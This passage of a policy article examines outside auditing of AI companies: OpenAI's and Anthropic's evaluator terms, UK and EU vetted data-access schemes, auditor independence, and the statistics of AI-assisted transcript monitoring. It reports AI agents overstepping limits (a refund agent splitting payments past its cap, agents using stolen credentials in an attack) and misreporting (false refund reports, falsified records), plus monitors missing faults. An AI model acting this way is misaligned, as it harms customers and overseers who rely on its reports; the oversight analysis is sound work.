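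Transluce can ask OpenAI for more access during a project. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publicly report what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. Charnock and colleagues go further, proposing that developers grant any additional request unless they have a specific reason to refuse, which they would have to share with the evaluator.

OpenAI can screen Transluce's staff for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. It pays for computing but doesn't pay Transluce or its staff for the pilot. If the two sides disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can raise the dispute with its contact at OpenAI, then with the company's executives, and then with the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also go directly to the committee.

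Most of the unusual terms concern publication. Transluce has editorial control over its report, apart from redactions, but it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It will examine at least one such model. If Transluce found that this model deceived its testers while the released ones did not, the public report would include only the results for the released models. The committee would receive the complete, unredacted findings, so someone outside management would know. But the committee is part of OpenAI's governance, and outsiders would have to trust it to act.

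Under its terms, Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to an Apollo statement quoted by Mowshowitz. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system had been switched off for a week, for example, Apollo could use the remark to decide where to look, but it could publish the fact only with formal confirmation from OpenAI or independent evidence such as a gap in the logs. There is a reasonable case for this rule, since people misremember things and talk loosely about systems they don't run. But it also lets OpenAI keep an employee's account out of the report if the records that would support it are outside Apollo's access.

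If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. It has a similar right over redactions. Apollo calls these its "meta-transparency" rights and considers them essential to the pilot. Redactions can cover the evidence behind a conclusion, but OpenAI may not request them simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce can also disclose whether OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and it will document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum.

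These rights improve on METR's June terms, under which OpenAI had to approve the whole post. They let readers learn that something is missing and roughly how much it matters, but readers still can't judge the missing evidence for themselves.

OpenAI can also ask for a delay. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the principles for outside assessments that OpenAI had published in September. They give AI companies time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. Security researchers commonly give software companies the same chance. A delay makes sense for a security hole that an attacker could use, but less so for a finding about past conduct, such as the refund agent's false report, because the company can't fix what has already happened.

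### The dispute over "employee-level" access

Altman made his promise on 12 September, after the Hugging Face attack and a similar pledge from Anthropic. Critics say the November terms do not fulfil that promise. Transluce, one of the assessors, says its access is "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access, although it includes internal information that outside evaluators have not generally had.

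NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) sets out the critics' main complaints. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said the assessors' access was very narrow. She said only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff can speak freely only with employees pre-approved by OpenAI. If anyone else contacts them, they have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. These terms would presumably make employees hesitate to raise concerns about management.

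Tomek Korbak, a former OpenAI employee, called Altman's phrase an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to walk back quietly. Korbak had been the technical contact for the outside evaluators in the Hugging Face investigation, so he knew how such access works in practice. But OpenAI had dismissed him and two other safety employees, Wang and Balesni, in October, which is a reason to treat his account with some caution. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, the three had already written that they had acted within the company's norms and feared it would use their dismissal to justify giving outside auditors much more limited access.

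Mowshowitz is more positive, praising the choice of assessors and pointing out that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them. But he notes that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, without mentioning Altman's stronger promise. In that accord, AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz hopes the pilot will lead to the access Altman described.

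Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said they were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models the company's researchers use. OpenAI also told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

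The assessors had their own reasons for accepting. Transluce describes the six weeks as a first step. It and OpenAI have agreed to aim for a more complete assessment with broader access in early 2027, but they have not settled the details. Apollo Research's decision is more surprising, because in September it had argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that meaningful external testing requires "employee-equivalent access". A day later, it warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked the access they needed. Less than two months later, it accepted what it calls "scoped rules of access". The right to explain those limits publicly seems to have mattered a good deal in that decision.

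Companies have some good reasons to start cautiously. Charnock and colleagues note that people working in an office learn things by accident, from an overheard conversation or a system outside the agreed scope, and that some of this could help a competitor. Evaluators' notes can also end up in court. After a data breach at Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a report by its security consultant. OpenAI, which has already had to give newspapers millions of chat logs, would be well aware of that risk.

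The critics are right that the access was narrower than promised. Charnock and colleagues define employee-like access by comparison with employees who do similar risk assessments or with senior alignment researchers, and few of those people would be limited to an approved list of colleagues and denied Slack. Whether the narrower access is enough depends on what the auditor is trying to find out. To count how often the refund agent exceeded its limit, an auditor needs the payment records and trajectories, and Slack would add little. To find out whether staff noticed the split payments months earlier and did nothing, the auditor would need their messages, or at least a frank conversation with someone who was there.

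### Anthropic's broader access

Anthropic's pledge came before OpenAI's. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the passage of Amodei's essay in which he calls on every leading AI company to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training processes as well as its finished models. Anthropic promised to start without waiting for the others.

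Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team had begun work on these terms. The team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). According to a Ukrainian-language report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, METR's staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Сизов also reports that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks. This is much closer to employee access than Apollo's list of approved contacts.

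The publication terms also look generous. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

METR's first big report from inside Anthropic, however, was published under a looser rule. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on computing, headcount and the use of AI. They took no payment, but Anthropic gave them free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

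METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, discloses that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could not describe some redactions clearly without revealing what they covered, but it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

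It is unclear why the rule was so much broader than the one Anthropic had announced three weeks earlier. The work began before Amodei's pledge, so the two sides may have kept to older terms. Anthropic had said in October that it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, and that evaluators would instead share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" with the public. METR apparently saw a great deal, but its report gave the public the conclusions and rather little of the evidence, so readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

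In September, before METR's team had formally started, Gyges rejected the whole arrangement, arguing that METR was too small and too close to Anthropic socially to be a meaningful check, and that Anthropic could revoke whatever authority it gave. The last point is the most relevant to access. Anthropic likens its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks, but bank examiners have legal powers that don't depend on the bank's goodwill. METR's redaction notice shows that an evaluator without such powers can still publish something uncomfortable for the company it evaluates, but not what would happen if the company decided to end its access.

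Anthropic is adding other evaluators. In September it announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Anthropic is also working with the evaluator SecureBio, and in October it was in early discussions with Hugging Face and others. Like OpenAI, Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

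### Access to data about users

Most of the agent records in these arrangements come from training, testing or the companies' internal use of AI. In training and testing, the customer with the broken pram would usually be invented, so the records contain many of the developer's secrets but probably few of anyone else's. The published terms of OpenAI's pilot don't provide for opening a business customer's trajectories, such as those of the shop's refund agent. Anthropic's evaluators may see some customer data, since it is one of the categories the company can redact, but this doesn't amount to an agreement to audit a customer's agent.

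In June 2026, OpenAI launched the Economic Research Exchange, a separate programme for economists who want to use its data (OpenAI, 2026). Selected outside researchers study how AI affects workers, companies and the economy. The programme resembles the first steps of the asthma project. Researchers propose a question and explain how privacy-protected use of OpenAI's tools could help answer it, and OpenAI judges the proposals on their methods, feasibility and fit with the programme's priorities. Successful applicants get a project with a defined scope, milestones, data governance rules and a review process. Applications closed in July, and OpenAI announced its first group of researchers in August.

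OpenAI didn't specify in its announcement whether the economists would see individual conversations, where they would work or who would check their results. The economists' purpose is statistical, in Bailie and Gong's sense, so they could often use aggregate figures. They are studying the economy, not whether OpenAI's agents behaved properly. OpenAI still has a commercial interest in their findings on jobs, for example, and it chooses the researchers and the priorities their proposals have to fit.

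## Who would count as a vetted auditor?

OpenAI and Anthropic each chose their own evaluators, and OpenAI also approves the evaluators' staff. Researchers who want confidential data from British public bodies, or from the largest online platforms in the EU, must instead satisfy a public authority. The British and EU schemes are for researchers and would need changes to work for auditors.

### Accredited researchers in the UK

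The Digital Economy Act 2017 lets public authorities share de-identified information for research. The UK Statistics Authority must first accredit the project, the researchers, and the organisations that prepare and host the data. The scheme excludes information that public bodies hold to provide health services or adult social care.

According to ONS, a researcher seeking full accreditation needs a degree with a substantial share of mathematics or statistics, or at least three years of quantitative research experience. The researcher then takes a free course on data security, the Five Safes and disclosure control, passes a test, and signs a declaration to protect confidentiality. Accreditation lasts five years, and the researcher's name normally goes on a public register. People who don't yet qualify can get provisional accreditation for three years if a fully accredited colleague supervises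 them and accepts responsibility for any breach.

The entry rules may loosen. ONS's *Digital Economy Act 2017* consultation, which closed on 23 October 2026, proposed reducing the required experience to two years and recognising training in mixed methods as well as statistics. These changes would better suit people whose skill is reading transcripts. The proposal also lists ten grounds for suspending or withdrawing a researcher's accreditation, including negligently letting a non-accredited person access identifiable data, a lapse similar to the borrowed logins at UK Biobank.

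The Act also makes it a crime for a researcher to disclose information that identifies someone, if the researcher knows that the Act forbids the disclosure or is reckless about whether it does. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. There are exceptions for preventing or investigating crime, for legal proceedings, for whistleblowing that employment law protects, and for journalism in the public interest. An auditor would need exceptions like these to report wrongdoing.

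But they don't apply to data from the tax authority. Researchers can share identifying tax information only with colleagues on the project and accredited reviewers, unless the tax authority consents. If someone used the scheme to investigate the tax authority, the authority could control what they reported.

The Act also protects companies' identities, because it defines a person to include a corporate body. If audits copied these rules, the refund agent's auditor would receive records prepared so that nobody was reasonably likely to work out which shop they came from. An auditor who worked it out anyway and named the shop could be committing an offence.

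Three members of a Research Accreditation Panel, at least one of them independent, consider each project and check that it is in the public interest. An outside authority therefore vets the people, but the public body that owns the data can still refuse to release it after the panel approves a project, as the UK Statistics Authority's *Accessing Data via the Research Accreditation Framework* explains.

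### Article 40, from application to access

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) largely removes that power to refuse. Under Article 40, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must give access to non-public data to vetted researchers who study "systemic risks" to society. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the procedure, which researchers have been able to use since late October 2025.

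*If at first you don’t succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes how a team of two computer scientists and a legal scholar at Dutch universities applied almost immediately for TikTok's data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied to the Dutch regulator, which could only give an opinion. The regulator in the country where the company is established makes the decision, and for TikTok that is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. It was responsible for 15 of the 25 services designated at the time, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA two year on and what’s next*.

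Each applicant must show an affiliation with a research organisation, declare independence from commercial interests relevant to the project, and promise to publish the results free of charge. Applicants must also disclose the project's funding, explain why it needs the specific data and time period requested, and describe the risks and safeguards. According to the Weizenbaum Institute's *Weizenbaum Policy Paper 14*, applicants outside the EU can in principle qualify too, provided they study risks within the EU.

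The regulator normally has 80 working days to decide. In February 2026 it rejected the TikTok application on five of seven counts, finding insufficient evidence of the researchers' status, their commercial independence, their security, their need for the data, and how they would publish results without exposing personal information. The researchers had full-time university jobs but failed to prove it because their documents weren't in one of the regulator's official languages.

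Goanta and Iamnitchi say they made the mistake of treating the process like a grant application when it was a legal procedure. They now advise applicants to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. A small nonprofit that evaluates AI models may not have all of these staff.

If the regulator approves an application, it sends the company a "reasoned request" specifying the data, the dates and the conditions of access. The company then has 15 days to ask for changes. It can object only that it doesn't have the data, or that giving access would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or in the protection of confidential information, particularly trade secrets. A company that asks for changes must also propose another way of meeting the request.

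The regulator has 15 days to decide on the objection. If the company claims a vulnerability, the regulator considers whether the company has substantiated the claim, how likely and how severe the harm would be, and how far the conditions of access already reduce that risk. Commercial considerations don't automatically justify refusing access, but they can justify stricter conditions. An AI developer that called its agents' reasoning a trade secret might therefore get the researchers restricted to a more secure environment, but couldn't count on the objection to block their access.

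A company that still disagrees has five working days to request mediation, at its own expense. The regulator can decline to take part, and its decision stands if mediation fails. The company can go to court at any point in the process. Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act* notes that a company that thinks a researcher is entitled to no data may need to appeal against the request itself under Irish broadcasting law, within a tight deadline.

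The regulator also decides how the researchers will see the data. It can have the company send them the data, or it can require a secure processing environment, in which they work on data that stay put, much as in a trusted research environment. The choice depends on how sensitive the data are and what the research needs. Either the company or a third party can operate the environment, but the regulator must require documents showing that the operator:

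- limits unauthorised reading, copying, changing and removal of data
- gives each researcher an individual login that opens only the approved data
- keeps logs of access for long enough to audit what happened
- provides enough computing power for the research
- monitors whether these measures work

The company also can't restrict standard analytical tools unless the request says so, and it must explain the data with codebooks, records of changes and similar documents. The evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack had to ask OpenAI for such explanations.

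Use has grown slowly. In a survey by the Irish regulator, 103 of 116 researchers planned to apply within the first year and expected to submit about 600 requests in total. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that regulators across the EU had received 49 by 19 May 2026. Some of these requests concerned AI features. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine's *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026), the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch has since used vetted access to study whether Google's AI-written search summaries draw readers away from news sites. So an organisation other than a university can obtain vetted access and use it to study an AI product.

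### ChatGPT from January 2027

On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. It was the first generative AI service to come under the DSA's strictest rules, according to the law firm Slaughter and May, and OpenAI must comply by January 2027. Vetted researchers should then be able to request ChatGPT's non-public data. OpenAI serves EU users through an Irish company, so the Irish regulator would presumably decide on the researchers' applications too.

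It is less clear whether they could get agents' records. The designation rests on ChatGPT's 159.1 million search users in the EU, but many conversations involve no web search. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", and Vermeulen and Lemoine observe that the decision doesn't appear to separate its functions. They compare it with Snapchat's designation, which was based on the app's social network and not its messaging. They think the chat function could still count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI must assess along with the search engine's.

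Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026), published six months before the decision, supports designating OpenAI, but OpenAI could use its reasoning to argue for a narrower reading. The article argued that ChatGPT fits the legal definition when its search function is separated from its other features. If only the search function qualifies, a researcher would need another argument to cover an agent that shops or writes code.

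The research must also concern a systemic risk. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) include among these risks illegal content and harm to fundamental rights (including privacy and a high level of consumer protection), elections, public security, public health, minors and people's well-being. The delegated act gives examples of data that researchers might request, such as records of content moderation and tests of new features. It doesn't mention agents' trajectories, but the examples aren't meant to be complete.

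The table applies both conditions to four kinds of record. No published decision appears to settle any of these cases, so the answers are only a plausible reading of the rules.

| Record | Part of the designated service? | Systemic risk? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT searches the web and answers a question about an election | Almost certainly | Yes, to elections |
| An agent inside ChatGPT buys something for a user | Arguable, as a related system | Possibly, if many consumers lose out in the same way |
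| The shop's refund agent, which runs on a model rented through the API | Probably not | Unlikely for one shop |
| An unreleased model breaks into another company during an internal test | Probably not | Perhaps to public security, but the risk has to come from the designated service |

The refund agent's case fits both conditions poorly. Its breach cost the shop €40 more than the rules allowed but left the customer better off, so it is hard to call the breach a failure of consumer protection. Article 40 would fit much better if agents at thousands of shops were wrongly refusing refunds, but the researcher would still have to show that those agents were part of ChatGPT.

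### How an auditor's work differs

Article 40 research already overlaps with auditing, because a researcher may test whether a company's measures against systemic risks work. But Goanta and Iamnitchi question whether the procedure suits forensic investigations, which they think may resemble contract research more than academic work. Audits of agent records would often be forensic investigations.

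An auditor checks the data holder's claims and may have to establish who was responsible, whether the shop for giving vague instructions, the developer for a model that worked around them, or an employee who saw the split payments and ignored them. Identifying the responsible party may be the purpose of an audit, but the British scheme tries to prevent this kind of identification.

EU researchers must promise to make their results public, and the UK Statistics Authority's *DEA Provisional Accredited Researcher Application Guidance v1.1* (2021) asked accredited researchers to commit to publishing. But an auditor who discovered a way to make the agent pay every refund twice shouldn't publish it before the shop has fixed it. An auditor who found evidence of a crime might have to take it to an authority and say nothing in public for months. Vetting should therefore require auditors to report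 to someone, without requiring them to publish everything.

Auditors also need to move faster and change direction more easily. The EU's 80 working days amount to 16 weeks, while the evaluators at OpenAI spent six days on their investigation. The approval covers only the research project in the application, so a vetted researcher who found something suspicious elsewhere in the records might have to apply again.

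The British scheme suits auditors better in this respect because it accredits people for five years and approves their projects separately. An authority could vet auditors before anything went wrong and then need to approve only the particular audit. It could also define that audit by the question to be answered rather than by a fixed list of data.

### Independence, skill and sanctions

Under Article 40, researchers need only be independent of commercial interests relevant to their project. The delegated act sets a stricter rule for outside experts a regulator may consult about an application. They must sign a declaration that they have no financial or personal ties to the company or the researchers, no interest in the outcome and no other conflict. An auditor's findings can damage a company much more than an expert's advice about access conditions, so the stricter declaration seems the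 better starting point for auditors.

But applying it literally could rule out many of the most capable people. AI safety is a small field, and evaluators often have friends or former colleagues at the companies they assess, which was part of Gyges's objection to METR. Owning shares in the company or having a pending job application there should disqualify an auditor. If the auditor left a job there years ago, it may be enough to publish the connection and add a colleague who has none. The declaration should also cover hostility toward the company. The three safety employees whom OpenAI dismissed in October know its systems well, but OpenAI could reasonably object to any of them auditing it.

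*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes grading an auditor's independence from 0 to 3. A company reviewing itself scores 0, and a second team in the same reporting line scores 1. A separate organisation paid by the company under audit scores 2. To score 3, an auditor must be appointed and paid by someone other than the company and have enforceable rights of access. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its assessment, but OpenAI selected it and can refuse its requests, so it would score below 3.

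Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that leading AI companies pay into a common fund, with the first contribution made through the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body. This would make it harder for a company to reward a friendly assessor, but the industry would still be paying for its own scrutiny. A fund also wouldn't by itself give anyone a right of access.

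Ghanem and Al-Bander also grade the independence of the auditor's tools. Auditors increasingly use AI to read records, and if they use the same family of models as the agent, both may overlook the same problems. If the agent and the AI auditor each miss a fault with probability *p*, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, the chance that both miss it is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

If the agent and the auditor each miss 20% of faults and their misses are uncorrelated (*ρ* = 0), they both miss the same 4% of faults. This shared share rises to 12% with a correlation of 0.5, and to 20% with perfect correlation, when the auditor catches nothing that the agent missed. Nobody has measured *ρ* for refund agents and their auditors, but the possible overlap is a good reason to ask auditors which models they use and who supplies them. METR, for example, used Anthropic's own models in its assessment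 of Anthropic.

The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. It would usefully add to vetting, because an auditor with no conflicts of interest can still work under a contract that makes independent findings impossible. But AEF-1 applies to evaluations, not individual auditors, so meeting it is little evidence that a particular person can find a split refund in a million trajectories.

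Official work on qualifications is at an early stage. In the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), the EU's AI Office sought experts for a workshop planned for July on how independent and qualified outside evaluators of the most capable general-purpose models should be. The requirements are for organisations that developers engage under the EU's code of practice for such models. They don't cover experts the Commission can appoint itself, and evaluating a model differs from investigating what a deployed agent did. Still, rules on conflicts of interest and competence could probably apply to auditors of agent records with few changes.

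A practical test would be better evidence of technical skill than a statistics degree or a record of testing models. The authority could give applicants invented trajectories, some with planted breaches such as split refunds, and count the breaches they find and the trajectories they wrongly flag. It could test teams as well as individuals, since few people know payment systems, language models and the law equally well.

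Sanctions would have to cover more than leaks. British law punishes researchers who reveal too much, and an EU regulator can withdraw a researcher's access. Auditors could also do harm by hiding a conflict of interest or signing off on records they hadn't examined, and they should also lose their accreditation for either. An auditor who reports a crime to the police needs legal protection, like the exceptions in the British Act, and that protection should not depend on the data holder's consent.

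### Who can turn an auditor away?

Security is a serious reason to screen auditors individually. A competitor or a foreign intelligence service might try to place someone on an audit team to copy passwords or reasoning text, and withdrawing that person's accreditation afterwards wouldn't recover the data. Companies may also know something relevant that a public authority doesn't, such as that an applicant is advising a rival.

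The declarations and training in the existing schemes might not catch such a person. The delegated act requires evidence about security arrangements, but not a background check on each researcher. For the most sensitive records, an authority would probably need to check identity, employment history and foreign or commercial ties, as governments do for contractors on secret projects.

The company under audit still shouldn't make the final decision. With a veto over staff, it could reject the people most likely to find problems and cite security as the reason. It might rarely need to use the veto, because evaluators who hoped to be invited back would be careful about whom they proposed. OpenAI's criteria for screening Transluce's staff are sensible, but OpenAI applies them itself.

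A company also gains influence if it can watch what auditors do. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that it is hard to fully trust evaluators' independence or results when they have too little privacy from the company. For example, if OpenAI could read an auditor's searches as they happened, it would know which employees the auditor suspected before the auditor interviewed any of them.

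Under Article 40, a company may object on grounds concerning the data or the security of its service, but not the researchers' identities. The regulator gives the company the researchers' names only where that is necessary to arrange access. This protects researchers from a veto, but a company may have no chance to point out a conflict of interest the regulator has missed.

For audits, it would be better to give the company the auditors' names and a short deadline for objecting, and to allow objections only over security risks and conflicts of interest. The company would have to supply evidence, and the authority would decide. If the authority upheld an objection, the audit organisation would send someone else, so the company couldn't stop an audit by objecting to one member of the team. The authority could also publish how often each company objected and how often it succeeded.

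## How could auditors examine more records than anyone can read?

A single AI agent transcript can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, the units in which AI developers measure text, according to *Analyzing long agent transcripts*, an overview from Transluce. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three evaluators describe working through about 1,300 transcripts of the Hugging Face attack, often many millions of tokens each. A token is about three-quarters of an English word, so a person reading 250 words a minute would take about 250 hours to read one transcript of five million tokens.

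Developers can also hold a great many transcripts. OpenAI monitored tens of millions of trajectories from its own coding agents in five months, according to IT Brief UK's report on the company's March 2026 disclosure. About 1,000 of them triggered moderate-severity alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the system. The refund agent's runs are much shorter and would take perhaps ten minutes each to read, but a developer whose model serves thousands of shops could hold millions of them.

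### How many records it takes to see one breach

Suppose a behaviour occurs in a share *p* of all runs, and an auditor reads *n* runs picked at random. The chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one example of a behaviour that occurs in a fraction *p* of runs, an auditor has to read about 3/*p* randomly chosen records, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. The lowest rate OpenAI's forecasting method can measure is about one run in 200,000. At that rate, the auditor would have to read 600,000 records. At ten minutes each, that would take 100,000 hours, or more than 50 years of full-time work for one person.

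This problem mostly concerns audits of developers and very large deployers, since a single baby shop wouldn't have 600,000 refund runs in a quarter. Even a rate of about one case in 200,000 runs matters in those audits, because ten million runs would contain about 50 cases.

The formula works only if the auditor draws the sample from all the runs. Misbehaviour can happen mostly within a short period, as when roughly 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face within a few days. A random sample from the whole year accounts for this, but if the developer supplied only one typical week, the sample would probably contain none of those runs, however many records the auditor read.

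An auditor who knows where breaches are likely can read fewer records. For their forecasts of very rare failures, Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from situations where misbehaviour is likely, then correcting the estimate for the skew. Suppose 1% of refund orders involve more than one payment, and these orders account for 95% of the agent's false reports. If about one in 2,100 of these orders has a false report, about 6,300 records would be enough. Reading them would still take over 1,000 hours, and the method is little help with misconduct that nobody has thought of.

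### Letting a model read first

The obvious alternative is to have an AI model read all 600,000 records and pass the suspicious ones to a person. Assume the model catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other records. The sample contains three real cases on average, of which the model flags 2.7, together with about 600 innocent records. A person can read these in about 100 hours, a thousandth of the original time. The chance that they include at least one real case is

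1 − *e*^(−2.7) ≈ 93%

which is only slightly below the 95% for reading everything. The person doing the reading has to stay alert, though, because only about one flagged record in 220 is a real case.

The result gets worse if the model misses more real cases. In the table, false flags stay at 0.1% and only the share of real cases that the model catches changes. The third column shows how common the behaviour could still be, at 95% confidence, if the auditor found nothing in the 600,000 records.

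| Real cases the model catches | Chance of catching at least one | Rate that a clean result could still hide | Records needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 93% | 1 in 180,000 | 670,000 |
| 50% | 78% | 1 in 100,000 | 1.2 million |
| 20% | 45% | 1 in 40,000 | 3 million |

So a weak model can make an agent look better than it is. An auditor who assumed that the model caught 90% of breaches when it caught only 20% would report that the breach was rarer than one in 180,000, when it could be happening at more than four times that rate.

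The assumed rate of false flags also matters, mostly because it affects the workload. Williams and colleagues ran several monitors based on GPT-5.2 on about 300,000 real ChatGPT conversations. One monitor, which classified each conversation as real use or a test, wrongly labelled 5.38% of them as tests. At that rate, the auditor would have to read more than 32,000 records, which would take about 5,400 hours. A monitor for reasoning about the oversight process flagged 0.12% of conversations, and one for explicit reasoning that the model was undergoing an alignment test flagged 0.018%. Some of those flags were presumably correct, so the rates of false flags were lower still. A rate of 0.1% therefore seems achievable for a narrow question, such as whether the agent paid more than €100 on one order without a manager's approval, but optimistic for a vague one, such as whether the agent behaved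 badly.

### Measuring what the model misses

An auditor can count the false flags by reading the flagged records. Misses are harder to count because they are among the records that nobody reads. The standard check is to have people read a random sample without seeing the model's verdicts, then compare their verdicts with the model's. If the refund agent breaks its limit in 2% of runs, a sample of 1,000 records will contain about 20 breaches, and the auditor can see how many of them the model flagged.

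If a breach occurs once in 200,000 runs, the same 1,000 records would almost certainly contain none, so the auditor would have to add a fair number of invented breaches to the sample. If the model catches 18 of 20 invented breaches, its true catch rate could plausibly be from 68% to 99%. If it catches 90 of 100, the range narrows to 82% to 95%.

*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that carries out scientific research and saves every step, along with separate "audit agents" that check the saved record. When the researchers planted errors by corrupting some of the claims, the audit agent achieved an F1 score of 96.5%. F1 combines the share of errors that a checker finds with the share of its findings that are right, so this score implies that the agent found at least about 93% of the planted errors. In a separate trial, human reviewers who could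 use an audit agent identified 14 times as many valid errors as those who reviewed the work manually.

These results are encouraging, but the conditions were favourable. The system's designers had organised its records for auditing, with versions of the code and data saved at each step, whereas a company's logs may be much messier. F1 also depends on how common the errors are. A checker whose flags are nearly all correct when many claims are corrupt can raise almost nothing but false alarms when only one record in 200,000 is corrupt.

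METR had a harder task and worse results. It used agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read the Hugging Face transcripts. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and METR didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for places where the attacking agents had falsified their own records found 96 but missed several that METR came across later. METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the reviewing agents' errors, but it also says the investigation would have been "completely infeasible" in six days without those agents.

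The reviewing model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. This is more worrying than carelessness because it pushed some of the errors in a consistent direction. In one case, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change to a private Hugging Face repository under a harmless-sounding description. The first reviewing agent's account didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second reviewing agent suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change. A reviewer with this habit might read the refund agent's remark that €90 and €50 "would both go through" and conclude that both payments were within the rules. The planted breaches should therefore include some in which the agent gives a plausible excuse.

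Auditors also need to measure the catch rate again whenever the agent changes. Williams and colleagues note that graders often rely on a model's written reasoning to detect deception, and that future models may reason less legibly, leave out key steps or hide their intent.

### What access, data and computing each contribute

Auditors could ask for more records, more computing power or deeper access to the model. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much each helps in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They trained small neural networks, called probes, to do an auditor's job, and varied the three resources separately. Access ranged from the model's output alone to its hidden layers, the intermediate calculations between input and output. They measured data by the number of queries or transcripts and compute by the size of the probe. They ran each combination 64 times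 on three tasks.

For the second and third tasks, they scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random bad case above a random good one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Task | Models audited | Gain from more access | Gain from more data or compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate how far a classifier's average predictions differ between two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | Average error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10 with more queries (for larger probes), and by 0.02 to 0.10 with a larger probe |
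| Detect whether the developer reported the model's response to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | AUROC rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | Little gain beyond about 100 queries per model; probe size rarely matters |
| Detect whether a language model's reply is a lie | Four open-weight models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | The first hidden layer adds 0.13; each further layer adds 0.01 or less | Going from 100 to 3,000 transcripts adds 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with them; a probe 25 times larger adds at most 0.035 |

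The resources can partly replace each other. In the lie detection task, 3,000 transcripts without hidden layers gave an AUROC of 0.90, 100 transcripts with one hidden layer gave 0.92, and 3,000 transcripts with one hidden layer gave 0.98. Goyal and colleagues conclude that audit rules should specify a bundle of resources for each purpose, and that a company unwilling to give access to a model's internals might sometimes offer more data or compute instead.

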